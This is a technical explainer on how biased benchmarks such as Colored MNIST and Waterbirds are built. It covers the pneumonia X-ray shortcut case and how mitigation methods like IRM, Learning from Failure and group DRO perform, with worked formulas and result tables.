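# Artificially biased benchmarks such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds: how they are built, and what they say about real bias

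## What a biased benchmark is meant to test

A *spurious correlation* is a link in the training data between the property a machine-learning model should predict and some other property. The link may fail once people use the model elsewhere, so researchers have proposed many training methods to stop models relying on such links. To compare these methods, they mostly use biased benchmarks, which are datasets built with a deliberate spurious correlation to stand in for those that arise unintentionally. Examples include Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are coloured by class, and Waterbirds, in which cut-out birds are pasted onto matching backgrounds.

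### A failure in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented one of those failures in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), and tested it on new X-rays from those two places and from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model's AUC was 0.931 on the hospitals it had trained on and 0.815 in Indiana.

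Much of the explanation is that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH. A network can therefore score well by recognising the hospital while learning little about lungs. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test films and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

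Zech and colleagues also scored the pneumonia model on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The model's 0.815 in Indiana is higher than both, so it doesn't show that performance collapsed there. A better interpretation is that the 0.931 did not measure how well the model detected pneumonia.

### The vocabulary in one table

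The counts for the two training hospitals make a two-by-two table, and most of the field's terms describe some part of it.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pneumonia** | 14,515 (bias-aligned) | 1,353 (bias-conflicting) |
| **No pneumonia** | 27,881 (bias-conflicting) | 110,767 (bias-aligned) |

Pneumonia is the *target attribute*, the property the model should predict. The hospital is the *spurious attribute*. Each of the four cells is a *group*, and a *group label* records which cell an example belongs to. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst.

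*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls an example *bias-aligned* if a rule based only on the spurious attribute would classify it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* if that rule would get it wrong. Here the rule is "Mount Sinai means pneumonia, NIH means none". *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds *bias-neutral* examples, whose spurious attribute does not point to any answer. Films from a third hospital would be bias-neutral if its pneumonia rate matched the overall rate of about 10%.

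These terms fit natural data loosely. Two out of three Mount Sinai films show no pneumonia, so the rule that a Mount Sinai film shows pneumonia is wrong more often than right. The hospital is still a strong cue for ranking films by how likely they are to show pneumonia, because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the films with pneumonia and only 20% of the films without.

The problem has several names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. The title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds "Clever Hans", the name of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

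### Why such failures are hard to study where they occur

Nobody knows exactly which traces the pneumonia model used. Zech and colleagues published heat maps highlighting a metal token that technicians had placed in the corner of the film, but those maps came from the network that identified hospitals. Even that network did not need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided each film in a sample of NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, nevertheless describe pneumonia classifiers as relying on the tokens, as others do.

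Images from a single hospital also contained cues to where they were taken. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours. A network told the two departments apart without error, and their pneumonia rates differed (41.1% and 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the different scanners only when they looked through the images by hand.

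Small numbers of positive cases add uncertainty. The Indiana set had 39 films with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) had even fewer positive cases in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They looked for signs that MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text, was using the make of scanner as a cue for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Only four of the 10,970 test films from one make showed the disease. Films from that make also had an "R" marker in the corner, so the researchers could not separate the marker's effect from that of scanner noise. In a second dataset, they looked at whether chest drains served as a cue, but the drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

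The right answer can be disputed too. Mount Sinai films were labelled positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used, so different labelling rules may explain part of the gap between hospitals. Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more treated a correlation as spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not what a human would use (53).

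All four objections apply in the pneumonia case, but only some apply to chest drains. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a drain, so a drain may predict the disease at almost any hospital, yet a model that detects drains is of little use to a patient who hasn't been treated yet. Zech and colleagues note that such a cue may generalise well and still have little clinical value.

### What injecting the correlation makes possible

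Zech and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by setting the correlation themselves. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients from their pooled data, with half of each set from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of each set. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
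| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When hospital and disease were uncorrelated, the two scores agreed. As the correlation grew in either direction, the score at the training hospitals rose and the score in Indiana fell. The fall is less certain than the rise, because Indiana had only 39 cases and the interval for the first row (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced row (0.645 to 0.819). Still, this is much better evidence about cause than the original comparison, because the sampling held the overall disease rate and the mix of hospitals fixed.

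In a biased benchmark, the builders choose the spurious attribute, so they know what the cue is. They decide how strongly it correlates with the target in the training data, and they can remove or reverse that correlation in the test data. If they generate the images, they can also produce as many bias-conflicting examples as they need. They also stipulate what counts as the right answer. In Colored MNIST, for example, the task is to name the digit, so colour does not count.

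In a *synthetic* dataset, a program draws the spurious attribute into each example. In a *semi-synthetic* one, the builders recombine real images or sample them to produce a chosen correlation. The five sets above are semi-synthetic, as is *SpurBreast* (2025), which splits real breast MRI scans so that tumours correlate with a chosen patient or image property in the training set but not in the test set. *Natural* datasets keep the data as collected.

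### Why ordinary training takes up the cue

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It searches for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. That average is also a sum over groups:

average loss = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the data × the average loss within the group)

In the set with pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, only 10 of the 20,000 patients are NIH patients with pneumonia. A model that gets all 10 wrong loses 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, and relying on the hospital helps with nearly all the other pneumonia cases. The average loss does not distinguish between a shadow on the lung and a token in the corner of the film. Using either one lowers it, so ERM trains the model to use both.

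*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment about cows and camels. If most cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, a network can cut its training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The usual test set does not reveal the problem, because researchers shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the same correlation ends up in both.

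Nam and colleagues found that a predictive cue does damage only if it is also easier to learn than the target. They took small photographs of objects and tied each kind of object to one type of image corruption in 99% of the training examples. A network trained to name the object scored 22.7% on test images without that link, against 80.0% for a network whose training data had no such link. When they swapped the roles, so that the corruption was the target and the object was the cue, accuracy was 98.3%, against 99.6% without the correlation. Such a swap is hard to carry out with a real bias, such as a link between hospitals and pneumonia.

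### Dataset bias and social bias

"Bias" in this literature means a spurious correlation in a dataset, while in public debate it usually means unfair treatment of a social group. A metal token on an X-ray is a bias in the first sense but not necessarily in the second.

The two overlap when the spurious attribute is a social category, or when the model fails on particular groups of people. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. With ERM, the network was 94.8% accurate on average and 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

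Social bias can also exist where the correlation is stable. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that returns mostly women when a user asks for a nurse. Most nurses are women, so the pattern would hold on new data, but people can still reasonably object to it. A method that removes only unstable correlations would not remove this one.

### The methods under test

A *mitigation method* is a training procedure meant to stop a model relying on spurious attributes. Ye and colleagues survey many of them, and five families recur. Reweighting and resampling methods even out the groups by drawing examples from small groups more often or discarding examples from large ones. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that this mostly matched more elaborate methods on four common benchmarks. Worst-group optimisation,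 which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, minimises the loss on the worst-off group instead of the average loss. It needs group labels for the training data. It also needs limits on how closely the network fits that data, because a network that fits every training example perfectly leaves no worst group to improve. Arjovsky and colleagues take data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The model should then ignore a cue whose strength varies between hospitals. Nam and colleagues train a deliberately biased helper network alongside the main one, and give more weight to the examples that are hard for the helper. This requires no group labels in training, but it assumes that those examples are mostly the bias-conflicting ones. Kirichenko and colleagues keep a network trained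 with ERM and retrain only its last layer, on a small set of examples with balanced groups. They found that such networks often learn the target's features well but weight the spurious ones wrongly in the last layer.

Researchers have judged these methods largely on injected correlations. Kuang and colleagues note that benchmark builders usually give the favoured combinations more than 95% of the probability, which is far more lopsided than the table for the two hospitals. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method often differs from one benchmark to another. So it is an open question whether a good score on an injected bias predicts success on a real one.

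## Drawing the bias in by program: Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Because the images have no colour, a researcher can write a program to add it and choose how often the colour matches the right answer. Researchers use the name Colored MNIST for two different datasets made this way. One has two colours and deliberately mislabels a quarter of the images, while the other has ten colours and correct labels. Scores on the two aren't comparable, and a network relies on colour for a different reason in each.

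### Two colours and deliberately wrong labels

Arjovsky and colleagues built the two-colour version to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), their method for learning from several environments. Their program treats each image in three steps:

1. It assigns a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. It flips that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
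3. It colours the image to match the final label (green for 0, red for 1), but switches to the other colour with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

Because of the second step, the digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. Without that step, the digit would predict the label perfectly and a model would gain nothing from colour. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% when the two are pooled. The table shows the calculation for each cue.

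| Digit points to the label | Colour points to the label | Share of training images | Share of test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| No | No | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The middle two rows are the cases where the digit and the colour point to different labels. In training, the colour is right in 65% of these cases, so even a network that reads every digit perfectly gets its lowest training error by following the colour and ignoring the digit. This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test.

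The measured accuracies are close to these calculations:

| | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour-only rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

No rule based on digit and colour can be right more than 85% of the time on new images from the training environments. ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% therefore suggests that the network also memorised some individual images. Its test accuracy of 17.1% would result from following the digit in about one in nine of the images where digit and colour suggest different labels, and the colour in the rest.

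The test score is far below the 50% expected from random guessing because the test environment reverses the correlation between colour and label. If colour and label were unrelated at test, the colour-only rule would score 50%. The model would depend just as much on colour, but the failure would look much less dramatic.

### How invariant risk minimization removes colour

IRM requires a representation (a way of turning an image into features) for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Among the representations that qualify, it picks the one with the lowest total training loss.

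Colour fails that requirement because a red image has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so the best prediction for a red image differs between them. An image of a 7 has the label 1 in 75% of cases in both environments, so a representation that keeps the digit and discards the colour meets the requirement.

Checking the requirement exactly is expensive, because the computer would have to find the best classifier for every candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

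objective = sum over environments of [loss in the environment + λ × (slope in the environment)²]

If all the model's outputs are multiplied by a number w, the slope is the rate at which the loss in that environment changes as w moves away from 1. If the slope isn't zero, making the outputs more or less confident would reduce the loss. A model that relies on colour and is 85% confident is underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time and overconfident where it is right 80% of the time. No single level of confidence minimizes the loss in both environments, so the penalty stays above zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

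IRM's 66.9% is about six points below the accuracy of the network that never saw colour, and is probably an overestimate. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran the task 100 times with random settings and a squared-error loss, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM model that performed best in the training environments did worse in the test environment than a model that outputs zero for every image.

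### Ten colours and correct labels

The ten-colour version of Nam and colleagues keeps MNIST's original task of naming the digit. They draw ten colours at random and pair each with a digit. The program then colours each training image according to these probabilities:

- the digit's own colour, with probability p
- each of the nine other colours, with probability (1 − p) / 9

The four values of p are 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%. At 99.5%, only about 300 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting, or roughly three for each of the 90 mismatched pairs of digit and colour. The program also varies the shade slightly from image to image.

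In the main test set, every combination of digit and colour is equally common, so colour carries no information about the digit. A colour-only rule scores 10%, the same as random guessing. It also scores 10% on the two-colour version, where that is far worse than random guessing.

Corrupted CIFAR-10, from Nam and colleagues, has the same design. It pairs each of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, with its own kind of corruption. One variant uses effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the other uses mostly noise and blur. When 99.5% of the 50,000 training images are bias-aligned, about 250 are bias-conflicting.

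### Why a network follows the less reliable cue

In the two-colour version, following colour is the best policy on the training data. In the ten-colour version, networks still follow colour, even though the digit always gives the correct label and colour gives it at most 99.5% of the time.

Nam and colleagues investigated this by swapping the roles of digit and colour. With 99% of the training images bias-aligned, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on the balanced test set, compared with 96.41% when the training data had no link between digit and colour. When they trained networks to name the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97% with the correlation and 100% without it. Corrupted CIFAR-10 showed a similar asymmetry, as the previous section described.

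The swaps are their evidence that only an easier cue does harm. They have two signs that a cue is easier besides the harm itself, so the argument is not circular. First, on data with no correlation between cue and target, networks classified colours more accurately than digits, and corruptions more accurately than objects. Second, the order of learning depended on which attribute was easier. When the cue was easier, the loss on bias-aligned images fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell only later. When the target was easier, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

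The word "only" is too strong, because every cue in these experiments was clearly easier or clearly harder than the target, so they provide little evidence about cues of similar difficulty. The share of bias-conflicting images also matters. When it rose from 0.5% to 5%, ERM's accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 35.34% to 77.63%, although colour was no harder to learn.

### Learning from Failure

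Nam and colleagues based their method, Learning from Failure, on the order of learning. They train a biased helper network alongside the main one.

The helper uses a modified loss, called generalised cross-entropy:

helper's loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the helper gives to the correct label, and q is a constant that Nam and colleagues set to 0.7. This loss multiplies the influence each image would have under ordinary cross-entropy by p^q, which reduces the influence of images the helper gets wrong much more than that of images it already gets right. Since the helper picks up colour first, training reinforces its use of colour.

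The main network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has a weight:

weight = helper's cross-entropy / (helper's cross-entropy + main network's cross-entropy)

Suppose the main network has a loss of 0.5 on each of two images. If the helper's loss on the bias-aligned image is 0.01, the image's weight is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02. If the helper's loss on the bias-conflicting image is 5, that image's weight is 5 / 5.5, or about 0.91. The main network therefore learns mostly from the rare images in which predicting from colour gives the wrong answer.

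These are the accuracies on the balanced test sets, using the snow-and-fog variant of Corrupted CIFAR-10:

| Bias-aligned share of training images | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 45.24% | 59.95% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 30.21% | 49.43% |
| 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 22.72% | 41.37% |
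| 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 17.93% | 31.66% |

When 99.5% of the training images followed the correlation, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 35.34% to 63.39%, still 33 points below a network trained without the correlation. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the remaining gap was 48 points.

Nam and colleagues also tested worst-group optimisation, which uses colour labels during training. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% of training images in their digit's usual colour, it scored 59.67%, a little less than Learning from Failure. This result may reflect the method more than the value of the labels, since most groups in that training set contain only about three images.

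The modified loss is essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the helper with ordinary cross-entropy, the main network scored 49.90% at the 99% setting, no better than ERM. With that loss, the helper learns something about digits as well as colours, so its losses no longer cleanly separate the bias-conflicting images from the rest. The method needs a cue that one network can learn almost in isolation, and colour on MNIST is about as clear an example as one could construct.

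### The role of the wrong labels

Much of IRM's advantage on the two-colour version depends on 25% of the labels being wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, varied that percentage. When it was close to zero, ERM was competitive with IRM even though ERM made no use of the environments. As the percentage rose, ERM's accuracy fell much faster than IRM's.

When no labels are wrong, ERM performs well even though colour is easy to learn and matches the label in 85% of images. An easy cue is therefore not enough to cause a failure when the digit predicts the label perfectly and the colour is wrong in the other 15%.

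Qiao and Low explain the effect of noise by counting what a network has to memorise. They analyse a linear model with so many features that it can fit every training example. Such a model could learn the target and memorise the examples with wrong labels. It could also learn the spurious cue and memorise all the examples that contradict the cue. In their set-up, the spurious route leaves more examples to memorise, and the difference is

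extra examples to memorise = n × (1 − γ) × (1 − 2η)

where n is the number of training examples, γ is the share in which the cue agrees with the true label, and η is the share of labels that someone then flips at random. Take 1,000 examples and a cue that agrees with 99% of the true labels. With no flipped labels, the spurious route leaves 10 examples to memorise and the other route leaves none. With 25% of labels flipped, the numbers are 255 and 250. The spurious route now costs only five more, so a cue that is simpler to represent can be the cheaper choice overall. Gradient descent tends towards the cheaper solution, with cost here meaning the size of the model's weights. More data makes the gap larger again, and in their simulations it did reduce the harm.

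Qiao and Low's analysis also offers another explanation for IRM's success on the two-colour version. They show that IRM's penalty can reverse the direction of training on an image once the model becomes very confident about it, which makes a wrong label hard to memorise. When they kept training with 25% of labels flipped, ERM memorised the flipped labels and IRM largely did not. Some of IRM's lead may therefore come from resisting noisy labels rather than from identifying colour as the unstable cue.

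IRM's lead over ERM didn't carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low made a version of Waterbirds with two environments that differ in their share of bias-conflicting images. ERM's worst-group accuracy on it was 81.5%, and IRM's was 78.5%. After they flipped 10% of the training labels, these fell to 64.6% and 63.3%. On a similar version of CelebA, IRM was ahead without flipped labels (75.4% against 71.7%, with a large margin of error) and behind with them (62.4% against 65.4%).

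They suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need less training, which leaves less time to memorise. A person's gender may be no easier to learn from a photograph than hair colour. The strength of the correlation also differed between environments by less than two percentage points in the photographs, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. These are conjectures, but each concerns a condition that Arjovsky and colleagues' recipe sets in IRM's favour.

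### What determines the colour

In the two-colour version, the program picks the colour from the final label, even when that label is wrong, so the colour is an effect of the label. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this arrangement anti-causal and doubt that it is typical, since in many datasets a person looks at the finished image and then writes the label.

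They built three more versions of Colored MNIST to see whether the arrangement changes the result:

| Source of the link between colour and label | Comparison of IRM and ERM at test |
| --- | --- |
| The label determines the colour (the original) | IRM much better |
| A hidden third factor affects both | IRM much better |
| Both of the above | IRM much better |
| The way images enter the dataset | No clear winner |

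In the first three cases, ERM did badly no matter how much data it had. The last case is covariate shift: the mix of images changes between environments, but the relation between a complete image and its label stays the same. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in this case ERM and IRM approach the same solution as data accumulate and need similar amounts of data to reach it, so ERM has no lasting error for IRM to correct.

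Arjovsky and colleagues had raised this issue themselves, in an imaginary conversation between two students at the end of their paper. One student argues that when people label images by looking at them, the link between image and label is often stable, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other replies that some labels come from elsewhere, as when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy. How well the original Colored MNIST models a real dataset therefore depends partly on where that dataset's labels came from.

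### Two ways in which the penalty fails

Even when the label determines the colour, small changes to the numbers can make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues reduced the two-colour task to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for the colour, to calculate exactly what each method learns. With the original numbers, the practical penalty produces the same digit-only model as the exact requirement.

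They then changed the rates so that 10% of labels are wrong and colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The digit now predicts the label better than colour does. The table gives each model's expected squared-error loss, where lower is better.

| | Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | Test, colour wrong 90% of the time |
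| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact requirement | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version of IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. With labels coded as −1 and +1, its output has magnitude 0.96 when digit and colour agree, but only 0.29 when they conflict. For ERM, the magnitudes are 0.94 and 0.45. A larger λ increases IRM's reliance on colour.

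This is because the penalty tests only the overall scale of the outputs in each environment. For this loss, the penalty is zero when the average squared output equals the average of output times label. Both averages change linearly with the rate at which colour is wrong, so a model that meets the condition at two rates meets it at every rate, and adding more environments of this kind can't rule it out. Two models that use colour meet the condition, as does the digit-only model, and IRM selects whichever has the lowest training loss.

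The failure affects only the models' confidence. All three trained models in the table follow the digit when the cues conflict, so all three would be 90% accurate at test. When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on images with these rates, IRM lost its advantage and performed about as well as ERM at test, rather than clearly worse as the calculation predicts. IRM fell behind more clearly when they used a network that processes the digit's shape and colour separately.

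Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a different problem, which also affects the exact requirement. Their dataset, CMNIST+, has three colours and very unequal classes. As in the original Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong.

| | Share of images in class 1 | Usual colour of class 1 | Usual colour of class 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
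| Training environment A | 90% | Green | Red |
| Training environment B | 10% | Blue | Red |
| Test environment | 50% | Red | Green or blue |

In this dataset, colour helps predict which environment an image comes from, and the environment helps predict the class. A model can learn to recognise the environment, then predict class 1 in A and class 0 in B. If it recognises the environment correctly, it is right 90% of the time in training, compared with 75% for a model that uses the digit. It also satisfies IRM's requirement, which rules out a feature only if the best prediction for the same value of that feature differs between environments. A feature that has one value in A and another in B can't be ruled out this way, because no value occurs in both.

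Guo and colleagues report that IRM's test accuracy drops sharply once more than 75% of each class's training images have the class's usual colour. Balancing the classes within each environment didn't solve the problem. They got much better results by adding a second penalty, which makes the features of each class overlap between environments. The weakness doesn't show up on the original Colored MNIST because its two training environments are so similar that a network can hardly tell them apart.

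Real environments are often easy to tell apart, as the two hospitals in the pneumonia data were. Those hospitals also had very different rates of disease, so IRM with hospitals as environments could go wrong there in the same way.

### Why colour is unusually easy to remove

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask more generally when an efficient algorithm can separate stable features from spurious ones. One of several favourable conditions they identify is that the spurious features are few and their correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. They class Colored MNIST as meeting this condition, along with Waterbirds and CelebA.

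Their diagnostic test shows how favourable a case colour is. For each feature, it takes the correlation with the label in every environment and subtracts the smallest from the largest. In the two-colour version, the correlation between colour and label is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so the difference is 0.2. For the digit's class, the correlation is 0.5 in both, so the difference is zero. Anyone who had colour and digit as separate features could identify the spurious one from these four correlations. A network starts from pixels, which is harder, but colour is still a simple function of them.

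The task is harder when the environments resemble each other or there are many features. In the linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyse, halving the difference between environments quadruples the amount of data that any method needs. If the environments don't differ at all, no amount of data is enough. They also construct problems that an exhaustive search of the data could solve but an efficient algorithm couldn't, provided that an unproven assumption about the difficulty of a related problem holds. They state explicitly that they aren't making this claim about typical benchmarks.

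Their own experiments show again that different tasks share the name Colored MNIST. With 2,000 training images, ERM scored 90%, IRM 91% and a grayscale model 93% on the shifted test data. Models that ignore colour can score at most 75% on Arjovsky and colleagues' version, so this must be a milder one. IRM beat ERM by only one point here, compared with the 50-point lead that made it famous.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how much the colour's error rate differs between environments. When the difference rose from 0 to 0.8, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%, which they attribute to the more informative environments. But ERM, which doesn't use the division into environments, also improved, from 54% to 76%. This is to be expected, because if two environments of equal size have error rates 0.8 apart, colour is right only 40% to 60% of the time in the pooled data, so using it does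 little to reduce ERM's training error. IRM was also seven points ahead of ERM when the error rates did not differ at all, so some of its benefit must come from something other than comparing environments.

The argument about colour is more persuasive than these experiments. Zhou and colleagues expect methods to struggle more when a spurious signal is subtle and spread over many features, and they cite DomainBed, a suite of image datasets from varied sources, as an example. The traces of a hospital in a chest X-ray were spread over most of the film, so they may be closer to that case than to digits coloured red or green.

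## Recombining real photographs: Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues added a spurious correlation to photographs rather than handwritten digits. In their dataset, Waterbirds, the target attribute is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious attribute is whether the background is water or land. They built it to test worst-group optimisation, which they call group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

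### How the images are made

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The recipe has four steps:

1. Sort the species into two classes. Seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon) are waterbirds. All other species are landbirds.
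2. Keep CUB's own division into training and test photographs, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation.
3. Cut each bird out along its mask and paste it onto a new scene. Water scenes are oceans or natural lakes, and land scenes are bamboo forests or broadleaf forests.
4. In the training set, give 95% of each class its matching background. In the validation and test sets, give each class water and land equally often.

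Sagawa and colleagues give the size of the training set and of its smallest group. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the counts for every group, and *ExMap* (2024) has the same numbers:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land (bias-aligned) | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water (bias-conflicting) | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land (bias-conflicting) | 56 | 133 | 642 |
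| Waterbird on water (bias-aligned) | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A rule that looks only at the background is right for 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images. In the training images, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 on water. A network that uses the background therefore has the most trouble with waterbirds on land.

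The balanced test set has 642 waterbirds on land, enough to measure an accuracy of 60% with a standard error of about two percentage points. With the training proportions, it would have only about 64, and the standard error would be about six points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set because they controlled how they made the images. They could not make more photographs for CelebA, and its test set has just 180 blond men.

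Because the test set is balanced, average accuracy is weighted by each group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so a network could get all of them wrong and still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

### The group DRO objective

Group DRO replaces the average loss with a maximum:

group DRO objective = largest, over all groups, of (average loss within the group)

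Suppose that a network's average loss is 0.02 on landbirds on land, 0.50 on landbirds on water, 1.50 on waterbirds on land and 0.05 on waterbirds on water. Its average loss over all training images is about 0.06, while its group DRO objective is 1.50. Cutting the loss on waterbirds on land to 0.50 would lower the overall average by 0.012. If that change also raised the loss on landbirds on land by more than 0.016, the overall average would rise, making the change worse under ERM. It would still be an improvement under group DRO, because the objective would fall from 1.50 to 0.50.

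The method is called distributionally robust because the worst group's loss is the highest expected loss possible on any mixture of the four groups. This guarantee covers only groups defined in advance, so it doesn't extend to a waterbird in a desert, for example.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws training examples, raises the weight of a group whose loss is high, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then updates the network, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which concentrated on whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually and takes almost the same time as ordinary training. The trained network doesn't need group labels to make predictions.

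### Why regularisation mattered

Sagawa and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained it in three ways. The standard method used 300 passes through the data and a weak penalty on large weights. The second made that penalty 10,000 times stronger, and the third stopped after one pass.

| Regime | Method | Worst-group accuracy in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
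| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | ERM | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 97.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 74.2% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the standard regime, both networks classify every training image correctly, with losses close to zero in every group, so neither objective has much left to reduce. A network can reach that point by memorising the 56 waterbirds on land and using the background to classify the rest, but it then fails on new waterbirds on land.

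A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising the whole training set, so it has to make some errors, and the objective determines where. ERM leaves them in the smallest group, where they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO can't leave them there, because it minimises the loss of whichever group is worst. Regularisation therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, and it made ERM's worst-group accuracy much lower.

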